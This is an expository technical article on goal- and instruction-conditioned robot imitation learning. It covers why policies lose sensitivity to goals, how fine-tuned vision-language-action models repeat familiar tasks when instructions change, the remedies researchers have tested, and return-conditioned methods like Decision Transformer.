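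Longer runs of actions solve only part of the problem. In the same experiment, policies that output five actions at a time succeeded about 72% of the time, but policies that output 30 almost never did, because long sequences are hard to learn. With the three cups, even the whole sequence of moves is unrelated to the final scene.

### How far a policy can move from habit

Zhou and colleagues also bound the distance between a goal-conditioned policy π* and β, the demonstrators' average behaviour in each state:

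E[ TV(π*, β)² ] ≤ E[ Δ_Q² ] / (8α²) + I(A; G | S).

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and 1 when they never choose the same action. Information is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The policy π* is the perfect clone of the relabelled data, reweighted by exp(Q/α), where Q is an action's estimated value and a larger α gives those values less weight. Δ_Q is the difference between the highest and lowest Q among the available actions.

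Plain cloning uses no values, so the first term disappears and only the information term remains. For the scene with two cups on the tray, the information is 0.41 in natural units and the bound on the distance is √0.41, or 0.64. The actual distance is 1/3, because the clone gives each of the two cups a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. For the final scene, the bound is zero, so the perfect clone behaves as it would without a goal.

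In reinforcement learning, the first term lets a policy depart from habit even when the goal carries no information about the recorded action. For example, a value function may show that a recorded action was a mistake. The bound allows this departure but doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also describes an ideal policy, averaged over the training goals. If the training data mixes near and far goals, the ideal policy still responds fully to the near ones. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a real network trained on that mixture will do the same.

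### Distant goals in training, nearby goals in the test

Policies trained on more distant goals are usually tested on more distant goals too, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the training or the test. Zhou and colleagues separated the two by giving each trained policy an *oracle planner*, a program that knows the best route and supplies subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. This let them test every policy on the same nearby subgoals, although the policies had trained on goals at different distances.

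Cloned policies became much worse at reaching these nearby subgoals as their training goals moved further away. Policies trained with reinforcement learning declined less. This happened both when the team drew goals uniformly from a window of future steps and when it sampled goals less often the further away they were. A longer window makes nearby goals a smaller share of the training set, so a shortage of relevant examples could explain some of the drop.

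On full OGBench tasks without the planner, cloning succeeded 6% of the time with one cube and 1% with two. Implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, succeeded 68% and 40% of the time. These gaps also include the effects of stitching and poor demonstrations, so they don't measure the information problem alone.

A further experiment replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the training goals with arbitrary recorded states. This directly lowers the information that goals give about actions, because an unrelated goal doesn't help predict the action. Suppose the goal specifies which of three cups to pick next, but the program replaces it with a random cup half of the time. A perfect clone then picks the requested cup only two-thirds of the time, and the information falls from 1.58 bits to 0.33. In the experiment, more random goals again lowered success on nearby subgoals.

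Random goals have no connection to the recorded action, unlike the goals borrowed for stitching. A value function can still use random goals as examples of places the action doesn't lead, but a clone learns the action as the correct way to reach them.

Training on distant goals can also help, as Lawson and colleagues' imagined goals did in the point mazes. Their policies had no planner and had to reach distant goals on their own, so they needed training examples with distant goals. How distant the training goals should be therefore depends on whether something other than the policy will break the final goal into nearby steps.

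*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) offers another explanation for failures on long tasks: greater distance to the goal makes both the value function and the policy harder to learn. A network that has to fit complicated rules for distant goals may have less capacity left for nearby ones. The random-goal experiment favours the information explanation for cloning, because unrelated goals add no new routes to learn. Both effects could still be present.

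### Sensitivity to the goal and to the state

Zhou and colleagues examined what the networks had learned by measuring the networks' *input Jacobians*. A Jacobian lists how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. They added up the sizes of these changes and calculated the shares that came from the goal and from the state.

As the training goals moved further away, the goal's share fell and the state's share rose. This happened with both cloning and reinforcement learning, and with two ways of representing the action distribution. In the cloned policies, sensitivity to the goal dropped sharply. Random goals had the same effect.

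A policy can reasonably have low sensitivity to a distant goal. For example, moving the tray slightly shouldn't change how the arm reaches for a cup. But the networks trained on distant goals were also less sensitive to nearby goals, which should affect the next action.

### Sobolev bootstrapping

Zhou and colleagues then tried to restore the missing sensitivity. *Sobolev bootstrapping* uses a policy trained on nearby goals to teach a policy that has to reach distant ones. It matches the teacher's derivatives as well as its actions, an idea known as Sobolev training. The main version extends an existing method called SAW and works as follows:

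1. A value function learns from the recordings how promising each state is for each goal.
2. A teacher policy trains only on nearby subgoals. These are 10 steps away in the cube tasks, 25 in the point and ant mazes and 100 in the humanoid mazes.
3. For each training example, the program takes a state, the recorded action, a subgoal from later in the same recording, and a final goal. The teacher receives the subgoal and the student receives the final goal.
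4. The student learns to copy good recorded actions and to match the teacher's action probabilities. Better subgoals count for more. This much is ordinary SAW.
5. The new term also penalises differences between the two policies' state Jacobians, ‖∂π_student/∂s − ∂π_teacher/∂s‖², again giving more weight to better subgoals.

The teacher is based on the idea that the best action for reaching a subgoal on the best route is also the best action for reaching the final goal. The program doesn't match the goal Jacobians, because the two policies receive different goals.

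The table shows average success rates over 16 OGBench environments, grouped by type.

| Environments | Cloning | Implicit Q-learning | SAW | SAW with Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 point mazes | 13% | 29% | 83% | 84% |
| 3 ant mazes | 18% | 35% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 humanoid mazes | 3% | 10% | 56% | 62% |
| 4 cube tasks | 2% | 28% | 29% | 44% |
| 1 scene with drawers and buttons | 5% | 51% | 63% | 74% |
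| 2 button puzzles | 1% | 61% | 18% | 28% |

Across all 16 environments, the new term raised the average success rate from 56% to 64%. Success rose in 13 environments, stayed the same in one and fell by one or two points in the other two. The largest gain was with three cubes, from 4% to 30%. With four cubes, the method still succeeded only 3% of the time, and on the smaller puzzle it remained far behind implicit Q-learning, with 15% success compared with 95%. Training took about 1.6 times as long as training SAW on the largest cube task and almost four times as long in the giant humanoid maze.

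### What the intervention shows about causes

Adding one term to the objective improved performance, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between sensitivity and success. Sensitivity to the goal also rose, although the new term involves only the state. Lower sensitivity to the state was not enough by itself, because simple penalties on the size of the state Jacobian left the success rate with three cubes at 4% or 5%.

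The pattern of sensitivity seems to matter more than its overall size. In an attempt to move three cubes, ordinary SAW was sensitive to all of them at once and failed at the first. The new policy was sensitive mainly to the cube it was handling, and it moved all three. When the task was to move one cube with two others nearby, the success rate rose from 18% to 74%.

Part of the gain in the mazes may come from the teacher being a smaller network than the student, since a small network may learn smoother rules. When Zhou and colleagues gave both networks the same design, the results with two and three cubes held up. In the giant ant maze, however, success fell from 87% to 80%, compared with 73% for SAW, and in the giant humanoid maze the advantage over SAW disappeared. The new term also worked less consistently with another subgoal method, RIS, where it lowered success with one cube from 81%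 to 59%.

These results don't show that low information caused the original failures. Sobolev bootstrapping uses the same recordings and relabelling, so I(A; G | S) doesn't change. The experiment shows that a network can learn a better rule from the same data when a teacher guides it. The gain may come from attending to the right cube, using the goal more, or both. The random-goal experiment does change the information, but it also fills the training set with misleading examples. The new term was tested only on top of value-based methods, so its effect on a plain clone is unknown.

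The Jacobian is also a poor substitute for measuring information. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe it as a local probe. Suppose a policy turns left for every goal left of the kettle and right for every goal right of it. A small change to the goal almost never changes the action, so the Jacobian is zero nearly everywhere, but if both sides are equally common, the goal provides one bit of information about the action. Changing the goal's units from centimetres to metres also makes the derivative 100 times larger without adding any information.

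### Unfamiliar requests and ignored instructions

A policy that makes little use of the goal will act much the same when the goal changes. If asked to put a cup on the unused right half of the table, it would probably follow the demonstrators' average behaviour and carry the cup to one of the usual places on the left. This is an inference from the results on nearby subgoals, because Zhou and colleagues did not test goals chosen to lie outside the data. A policy that responds little to familiar goals could still respond erratically to very unfamiliar ones.

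Work on written instructions supports the first half of this argument. There, the goal can be uninformative for a different reason: the picture already gives it away. In Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, the limit is

I(A; L | V) ≤ H(L | V),

where L is the instruction and V is the camera image. If every scene with a bottle comes with the instruction to pick up the bottle, H(L | V) is zero and the instruction adds nothing. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point out that a recording contains many images and actions but only one instruction, which further encourages a network to rely on the image. In the example that *APT* (2026) gives, a visible drawer almost always means an instruction to open or close it.

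Lian and colleagues tested how much the instructions mattered by comparing a model trained without them to one that had them. RoboCasa and LIBERO are simulated manipulation benchmarks.

| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
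| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In most of these tests, the scene nearly determines the task. In LIBERO Goal, the same scene is used for several tasks, and the model without instructions succeeded about one time in ten. High scores in the other rows are therefore weak evidence that a model uses its instructions. The comparison doesn't prove that the models trained with instructions ignored them, and the 97.4% shows that the same design can learn to use them when the data require it.

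*LA4VLA* (2026) provides more direct evidence by keeping the instruction the same and changing the image. With matching images, opposite instructions produced clearly different movements, with a separation score of 0.55. With a different image of the same scene, the score fell to 0.05. When the new image came from a recording of the opposite movement, the robot's predicted path shifted towards the path the image implied.

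Policies can also ignore goals given as predicted video. Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*, studied robots in which one network predicts the coming frames and another uses them to choose actions. In an unfamiliar combination of familiar tasks, the first network sometimes predicted the right future while the second ignored it and followed a path from training. In successful attempts, the action network tended to attend more to the predicted frames relative to the current one. This ratio fell during grasping, when the robot needs the current frame for precision, so a low ratio isn't always a fault.

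Mishra and colleagues used this measure to strengthen the influence of the instruction and the imagined plan when the policy was already attending to the future. Success rose from 55.7% to 59.4% on unfamiliar combinations and stayed at about 94% on familiar tasks. The gain is small, and a policy can respond strongly to an instruction and still choose the wrong task.

The LIBERO Goal result suggests that the operator at the cup table could record demonstrations by starting from the same arrangement of cups and carrying out a different request each time. The image alone would then not be enough to predict the action, so the network would have to use the request to fit the data. This change alone wouldn't teach the network what to do on the right half of the table.

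## Robots that repeat a familiar task when the instruction changes

In most current robot models, the goal is a written instruction. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces these vision-language-action (VLA) models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google made RT-2 by taking a language model that could also process images and training it to output robot actions directly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA model on 10 November.

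Developers usually start with a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text, then train it on robot recordings. In π0.7, this pretrained network has about 4 billion parameters, and an "action expert" with 860 million parameters uses its output to generate movements. Each training example contains recent camera images, the robot's joint positions, an instruction and the next 50 recorded actions. At run time, according to Ai and colleagues, the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of its 50 predicted actions while the model prepares the next batch.

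The training objective is still goal-conditioned cloning, with the instruction ℓ in place of the goal g. Pretraining may teach the network what "plate" and "cabinet" look like, but it has to learn from the robot recordings how those words should change the arm's movements.

### Testing on the training tasks

Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites. In the Spatial tasks, the robot picks up the same black bowl from different places, and in the Object tasks it handles different groceries. The ten Goal tasks all use one scene, and the Long tasks have several steps. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they were trained on. The instruction, objects, background and definition of success stay the same, and the starting positions differ only slightly, so a policy can score above 90% by repeating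 what it has seen.

Their extended benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, changes more. The arm should still do what it did in the recordings if the instruction is reworded or the bowl is a new colour, but it should do something else if two objects swap places or the instruction names a new target. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of change *nuisance* and the second *counterfactual*.

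Zhou and colleagues reported that the performance of three models nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed. With objects in new positions in the Goal scene, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from another scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

However, Chen and colleagues found that the released test program mistakenly took the instruction from each task file's name instead of the file's contents. When the target changed, the policy still received the old instruction, and the program counted obeying it as a failure. In the rewording tests, the policy never received the new wording, so those scores didn't measure how it handled rewording. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the problem. The position tests keep the original instruction, so the mistake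 doesn't affect them.

Chen and colleagues corrected the program and tested π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, after fine-tuning both on LIBERO. The table shows their results averaged over the four suites, with 500 attempts per suite for each type of change.

| Change | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | 96% | 92% |
| Objects look different | 87% | 77% |
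| Objects swap positions | 27% | 1% |
| New target | 26% | 20% |

The new tasks were feasible. A simple program that read the target from the instruction and knew every object's exact position completed 90 of 100 Object tasks with new targets, while π0.5 completed 11%.

Some changes make a robot fail even when its task stays the same. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a new camera angle cut π0's success rate from 94% to 16%. A robot can therefore fail because it misjudges the scene, even if it would have chosen the right task.

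### What the arm did instead

A success rate doesn't show what the robot did when it failed. Chen and colleagues therefore made 381 targeted changes to instructions or scenes and recorded a video of π0.5's attempt after each one. An annotator compared each attempt with the original task, the requested one and the other tasks in the demonstrations, then chose one of seven labels. Attempts that matched the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture of demonstrated tasks counted as *retrieval-like*.

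A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the videos. The two annotators agreed 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was retrieval-like. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78. When they used all seven labels, they agreed 74% of the time and kappa was 0.61. The researchers also checked the labels with a program that found the closest recorded trajectory. Its result matched the human label in 87 of 99 usable cases from the Goal suite.

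| Outcome | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar behaviour | 69% | 73% |
| Requested behaviour, or close to it | 27% | 14% |
| No coherent behaviour | 4% | 13% |

π0.5 performed the original task in 52% of all attempts, another recorded task in 15% and a mixture in 1%. For example, when the instruction changed from putting a bowl on the cabinet to putting a plate there, the arm could still grasp the bowl cleanly and put it on the cabinet.

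These percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose to make. In 90 of the 381 probes, the familiar behaviour could still have been acceptable, for example because the target had moved by only 10 cm. Without those probes, the retrieval-like share for π0.5 rises to 87%. The next table shows how many of π0.5's attempts had each outcome for eight of the changes.

| Suite and change | Original task | Another recorded task | Requested task | No coherent behaviour |
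|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: new object | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: new destination | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several changes at once | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object: two objects swapped | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target moved by 10 cm | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Object: swapped and moved | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the nine probes in the last row, the researchers swapped the named object with another one, then moved that other object by 10 cm, without changing the instruction. Each time, the arm reached for the other object at its new position instead of the named one.

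In the nine probes, π0.5 used its cameras to guide the arm, but towards the wrong object. An arm replaying fixed coordinates would have missed by 10 cm, so the probes don't fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that robots reach for memorised locations.

"Retrieval-like" describes the arm's behaviour, not how the network produced it. Bilinear Flow Policy is designed to look up a recorded demonstration, but π0.5 has no lookup step.

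### Ignored instructions and misread instructions

One explanation is that the models ignore the instruction because the scene usually reveals the task. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on the Object tasks. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", the success rate fell nearly to zero, and the models still tended to try to pick up the soup.

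Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the same effect in three models. Averaged over the four suites, removing the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 69%, π0.5's from 97% to 52% and π0's from 94% to 19%. In the shared Goal scene, none of the three succeeded more than about 10% of the time without an instruction.

A further test used instructions for 50 new but feasible tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 followed the new instruction in 13% of attempts and completed the old task in 61%. OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 0.4% and completed the old task in 79%. In the Spatial scenes, removing the object used in the old task raised π0.5's success on the new instructions from 24% to 54%. π0.5 could therefore do many of the new tasks, but the familiar object led it to repeat the old ones.

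Fang and colleagues explain this with the same form of Bayes' rule as the earlier analysis of cloning, replacing the goal with the instruction. If the robot's habit in a scene is strong enough, a weak signal from the instruction won't change what it does.

In the Goal results, however, the robot did respond to the new wording, though it chose the wrong task. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the arm performed another recorded task in 21 of 30 attempts. A policy that ignored the instruction would have kept doing the original task.

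Both explanations can be right, because the suites provide different cues. In the Goal suite, only the instruction identifies the recorded task, while in the other suites the scene and the instruction each identify it almost perfectly, so a policy can rely on either. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026), which compares methods for learning tasks one after another, provides further evidence that a policy can respond to an instruction without following it. Of the methods compared, DMPEL's actions changed the most when the instruction changed, yet it still completed the original task in 51% of attempts when the instruction didn't fit the scene.

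The difference matters for the remedy that Fang and colleagues propose. Their program calculates one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

A value of ω above 1 strengthens the instruction's effect. With a separately trained network predicting the action without an instruction, this raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13% to 22% and cut its completion of the old ones from 61% to 36%. The method needs no new demonstrations for the robot model. But if the instruction steers the policy towards the wrong recorded task, strengthening the instruction's effect could make the error worse.

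### Replacing the network's internal state

Chen and colleagues also looked inside the network for the choice of task. In π0.5, the pretrained part turns the images and the instruction into stored lists of numbers, called a *key-value cache*, which the action expert uses to generate movements.

They took 45 attempts in which a changed Goal instruction had led the arm to perform another recorded task. For each, they compared the cache for the changed instruction with the caches for the ten training instructions, keeping the camera image the same. In 34 cases, the closest of the ten belonged to the task the arm had actually performed. Comparing the instructions' words alone identified that task in only 22 cases. The cache therefore contained information about which task the arm performed beyond what similarity of wording provided.

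A correlation like this doesn't show that the cache causes the choice, so the team replaced the cache while the robot was working. They used all 50 ordered pairs of Object tasks in which the second task's object was present in the first task's scene. The robot was given the first task's scene and instruction, but every time the policy chose actions, the team replaced its cache with one calculated from the second task's opening image and instruction.

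With four attempts per pair, the gripper ended nearer the second task's object in 109 of 200 altered attempts and in none of the 200 controls. Every control completed the first task, but none of the altered attempts did. A similar replacement in GR00T-N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 attempts.

No redirected robot completed the second task. The replacement cache came from a single opening image, so the action expert no longer received up-to-date visual information about the scene. The results for π0.5 also depended heavily on the pair. 25 pairs redirected the arm in all four attempts and 21 in none, so the 200 attempts provide less evidence than 200 independent attempts would.

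Because the cache combines image and instruction, this experiment can't separate their effects. A smaller experiment kept the image fixed and, for a single decision, replaced the cache with the one for a different instruction. The change in movement pointed more towards the movement recorded for that instruction (average cosine similarity 0.44) than towards the movements recorded for other tasks (0.18). A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no alignment.

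### Two policies with the same training loss

Cloning can produce this behaviour even when training works perfectly. Chen and colleagues compare two idealised policies. A *grounded* policy works out what the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), and uses a function G to find it in the current scene s:

π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | G(s, r(ℓ))).

A *lookup* policy finds the recorded instruction most similar to the new one and performs the behaviour that went with it:

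π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) = argminⱼ d(f(ℓ), f(ℓⱼ)).

Here f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, d measures the distance between two such lists, and k(ℓ) is the index of the recorded instruction closest to ℓ.

Suppose that in every recording of "put the cup on the tray", the tray is to the left of the cup. The grounded policy, which locates the tray, and the lookup policy, which only matches the instruction to a movement, will both move left. They fit the recordings equally well, so minimising the training loss doesn't select one over the other. If someone moves the tray to the right of the cup, only the grounded policy will reach it.

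The same is true of the loss used to train π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Both learn by *flow matching*, which mixes a recorded action a with random noise a₀ to get aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta, and trains the network to predict a − a₀. The best possible prediction is

v*(aₜ, t | s, ℓ) = E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ].

If all recordings of an instruction show nearly the same movement, replacing s and ℓ with k(ℓ) barely changes this average, so a network can reach a low loss without learning how the movement should depend on the scene.

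Now suppose the tray is on the right in half of the recordings. A lookup policy can learn that both directions are possible, but not which one the current scene requires. It does best by assigning each a probability of one half, which loses one bit of log-probability at the first turn. A grounded policy avoids that loss, so training now favours using the scene.

### One instruction in several scenes

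Chen and colleagues build such examples in a method called *Equivariant Counterfactual Training*. In the LIBERO simulator, it works as follows:

1. The program takes a demonstration and mirrors the positions of the objects, sometimes shifting them as well. The instruction stays the same.
2. It transforms the gripper's path in the same way.
3. A controller follows the new path in the new scene. The program records the movements and keeps the demonstration only if the task succeeds.
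4. During training, each original demonstration and its counterpart go into the same update, and the program adds their ordinary imitation losses: L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′).

The team compared this with standard training on π0.5, keeping the number of updates, the number of examples per update and the trainable parts of the network the same. The table shows averages over the four suites and three training runs.

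| Training | Objects swap positions | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 36% | 21% |
| With transformed demonstrations | 56% | 30% |
| With transformed demonstrations in paired updates | 59% | 28% |

All three versions succeeded on about 95% to 97% of unchanged tasks. Most of the improvement with swapped objects came from the new demonstrations, though pairing also helped a little. Pairing did not help with new targets.

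Results for individual tasks show that the improvement closely follows the new data. When the instruction in a Spatial task named a new destination, the official version of π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 attempts, while the retrained version did so in 3 of 30. When the instruction named a different object, both versions still usually picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data mentions the same black bowl, so the policy could learn those tasks without using the object's name.

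Across all 381 probes, the retrained policy performed or nearly performed the requested behaviour in 48% of attempts, up from 27%, while the share of retrieval-like attempts fell from 69% to 47%. Unlike the official version, the retrained one also kept its language model fixed during fine-tuning, so the new examples may not account for the whole difference.

An early version of the method mirrored scenes from front to back for the Object tasks, and success on the unchanged tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The required movement had changed, but the most prominent landmarks stayed in much the same parts of the camera image, so the policy was trained on two different movements for scenes that looked alike. Mirroring from left to right kept success at 93%, and front-to-back mirroring with an additional shift raised it to 97%.

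Varied actions therefore help only if the policy can tell from the scene which action is right. But this didn't solve the swapping problem. In the same early tests, the left-right version succeeded on just 1% of swapped tasks, and the front-to-back version with a shift on 2%. Later models trained on all four suites together made much larger gains.

More of the original data didn't help either. Chen and colleagues increased the share of the demonstrations they used from 25% to 100% while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Success with swapped objects barely changed on three suites and fell from 40% to 24% on the Object tasks. Further training with reinforcement learning on the original tasks changed the standard policy's score by at most four points on every counterfactual test. The reward came only from familiar instructions and scenes, so it did little to teach the policy a different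 response.

The team also tested the idea on a real robot arm that picks up one of four objects and puts it in a box. Each policy learned from 400 demonstrations. The standard policy trained on 100 demonstrations per object, all in one layout. The others trained on 25 per object in each of four mirrored layouts.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired updates |
|---|---|---|---|
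| Familiar positions | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| New positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| New object in new positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two objects swapped | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

One of the four layouts happened to match the swapped arrangement, so the team trained separate policies without that layout for the last row. Some of the gain at new positions may come from training with the objects in more places. Whatever the cause, collecting 25 demonstrations in each of four layouts was far more useful than collecting 100 in one.

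Sometimes the recordings already contain suitable pairs. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, has the same drawers and switches in different places in different scenes. Pairing recordings that have the same instruction raised π0.5's rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76% of test sequences, with no new demonstrations. This result comes from one training run per method.

### Newer tests and broader training

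The previous section suggested recording several different tasks from the same starting scene, so that the picture alone can't identify the task. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that this may not be enough. In a real-robot test, six tasks all began with the same arrangement of four objects. The model VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction, and succeeded at none of the tasks. Its pretrained vision-language part stayed fixed during training, and the rest of the network didn't learn to vary its output with the instruction. A modified version succeeded 50% of the time with the original instructions and 40% with new wordings.

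High scores on LIBERO-Plus are only limited evidence that newer models have overcome this problem, because most of the benchmark's changes, such as new lighting, camera noise and rewording, don't alter the requested task. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 88% there, about two points above π0.5, but says that its method doesn't by itself solve large rearrangements of the scene. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) describes a real-robot benchmark that tests whether the robot's decision stays the same after a paraphrase and changes when the task changes.

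*ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests 2,826 cases in which something the task depends on is no longer true. The models often kept approaching the original task's target, even when they failed to complete the task. Successful demonstrations contain few examples of when to stop, so adding more of them would not necessarily fix this.

The best evidence that VLA models can do more than repeat recorded tasks comes from broader training. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 without fine-tuning it for each task. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, it followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than π0.5 and its successor, π0.6. It also did much better than both on the reversed rubbish-and-dishes task mentioned earlier.

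Another reversed task was to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings only showed the opposite. Success depended on a separate image generator, trained on web data, that turned the instruction into pictures of the next few seconds, which the robot model could use as goals. This suggests that the instruction alone was often not enough to overcome the habit learned from the recordings.

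π0.7 also performed short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones with a cloth. With a robot that had no laundry-folding data, it folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators trying the same task on that robot for the first time succeeded 81% of the time. Longer tasks were harder. Simply asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer didn't work, but a person could guide it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team could then train a second model to give those instructions.

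The variety of the training tasks mattered. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most diverse tasks, success on new short tasks fell substantially. Removing a random 20% reduced it much less.

A different model, Generalist's GEN-1.5, can take a goal from a single demonstration. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes how people perform a task with handheld grippers for 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then attempts it with objects in new positions and no further training. Generalist compares this short demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. In another example, the robot had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, and used a banana when the researchers took the brush away. These examples show flexible behaviour, but they don't test whether the model follows changed written instructions.

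Ai and colleagues say that their dataset for π0.7 is too large and varied to establish which tasks are unseen. They report success rates of 60–80% on tasks or combinations of task and robot that they consider unseen, and often above 90% on familiar ones. Repeating the usual behaviour can't explain success on the reversed tasks, however, because they directly oppose a known pattern in the recordings.

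These results show that VLA models can do more than repeat a recorded task, but they don't contradict the findings about fine-tuned models. π0.5 also had broad pretraining, and it still reverted to familiar behaviour after fine-tuning on LIBERO. Ai and colleagues themselves note that a model will often ignore language in a scene where the recordings always show the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test general-purpose models without task-specific fine-tuning.

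Some companies now also let customers fine-tune these models on their own recordings. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets developers upload robot data, fine-tune the company's latest models and control their own robots with the results, while the models run in the cloud. A developer who records every task in a single layout could have the same problem as the one-layout arm, which succeeded in all 40 trials at familiar positions but only 3 of 40 at new ones.

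## Requests for higher returns or tighter constraints than the data contain

A user may want a familiar task done better than in any recorded demonstration. At the cup table, that could mean more cups per minute or fewer spills than the operator ever managed. The user usually specifies this as a number, either a target return or a limit on a quantity such as spills, and can easily enter one outside the range of the data.

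### Labelling each step with the return that followed

Return conditioning gives every recorded step a label, the *return-to-go*, which is the total reward from that step to the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

Suppose a robot earns one point for each cup it puts on the tray, and in the best recording it places one cup in each of four steps. Each step is labeled with the points earned from that step on, so the labels are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The network learns to predict each action from the label and the state. Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) also receives the recent history, usually the last 20 to 50 steps.

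Nobody knows the future reward when the robot is running, so the user supplies the first label:

1. The user asks for a return of 4.
2. The network receives this target and the current state, and outputs an action.
3. The robot carries out the action and earns a reward of 1.
4. The program subtracts the reward, which leaves a target of 3, and adds the new state to the history.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode ends.

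The subtraction gives the target the same meaning as the training labels. Without it, the target would still be four more cups after the policy had moved three.

Now suppose the user asks for 8 and the robot still moves one cup per step, as in the best recording.

| Step | Label in the best recording | Remaining target | Target per remaining step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
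| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5.0 |

The robot never makes up the missing four points, so the request becomes less like the recorded data as time runs out. RvS, the simpler method, uses a feed-forward network and takes the last column as its input. That input was always 1 in the recording.

### Just asking for the best policy

Jang (2021), in *Just Ask for Generalization*, argued for expecting more than the data contain. Supervised learning can absorb large and varied datasets, whereas reinforcement learning needs many trial runs to estimate each improvement, or must build value estimates on other estimates, which makes training unstable. Jang therefore proposed learning all the policies in the data, good and bad, and then asking for the best one. The network trains on many tasks related to the target task, which is left out of training and named only at run time. The task labels should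 divide the data in a way that lets the network generalise to new labels, and Jang suggested natural language for this.

Jang's examples included an image generator that drew a baby panda looking into a mirror, which was probably not in its training data. Another was AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Imitating players of all levels, with their skill as an input, worked better than imitating only the experts. So poor play can be useful training data, but the requested skill level was still in the data.

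The original illustration of Decision Transformer has the same limit. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 random walks of ten steps on a network of 20 points. Each step spent away from the goal lowered the return by one point, so the shortest path had the highest return. After training, the model's paths were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8% of them were not part of any single training walk. However, the program chose its targets by multiplying the model's probability for each return by a factor that strongly favoured short paths, so it requested the best return that was plausible under the model, not an arbitrary high number.

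Asking for a rare but recorded outcome can work well. In another test by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and open a door in a third. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. Decision Transformer, trained on 10,000 random attempts and asked for success, succeeded 94.6% of the time. A policy trained simply to imitate the successful attempts did about as well, at 95.1%.

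Asking for a high return seems mostly to make Decision Transformer imitate the best recordings in its data. On a set of simulated movement tasks, it averaged 56.1, and a policy trained to copy only the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Copying only the best data did much worse when data were scarce. In the Atari game Breakout, that method scored 29 and Decision Transformer scored 268, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Decision Transformer evidently learned useful things from the poorer recordings too.

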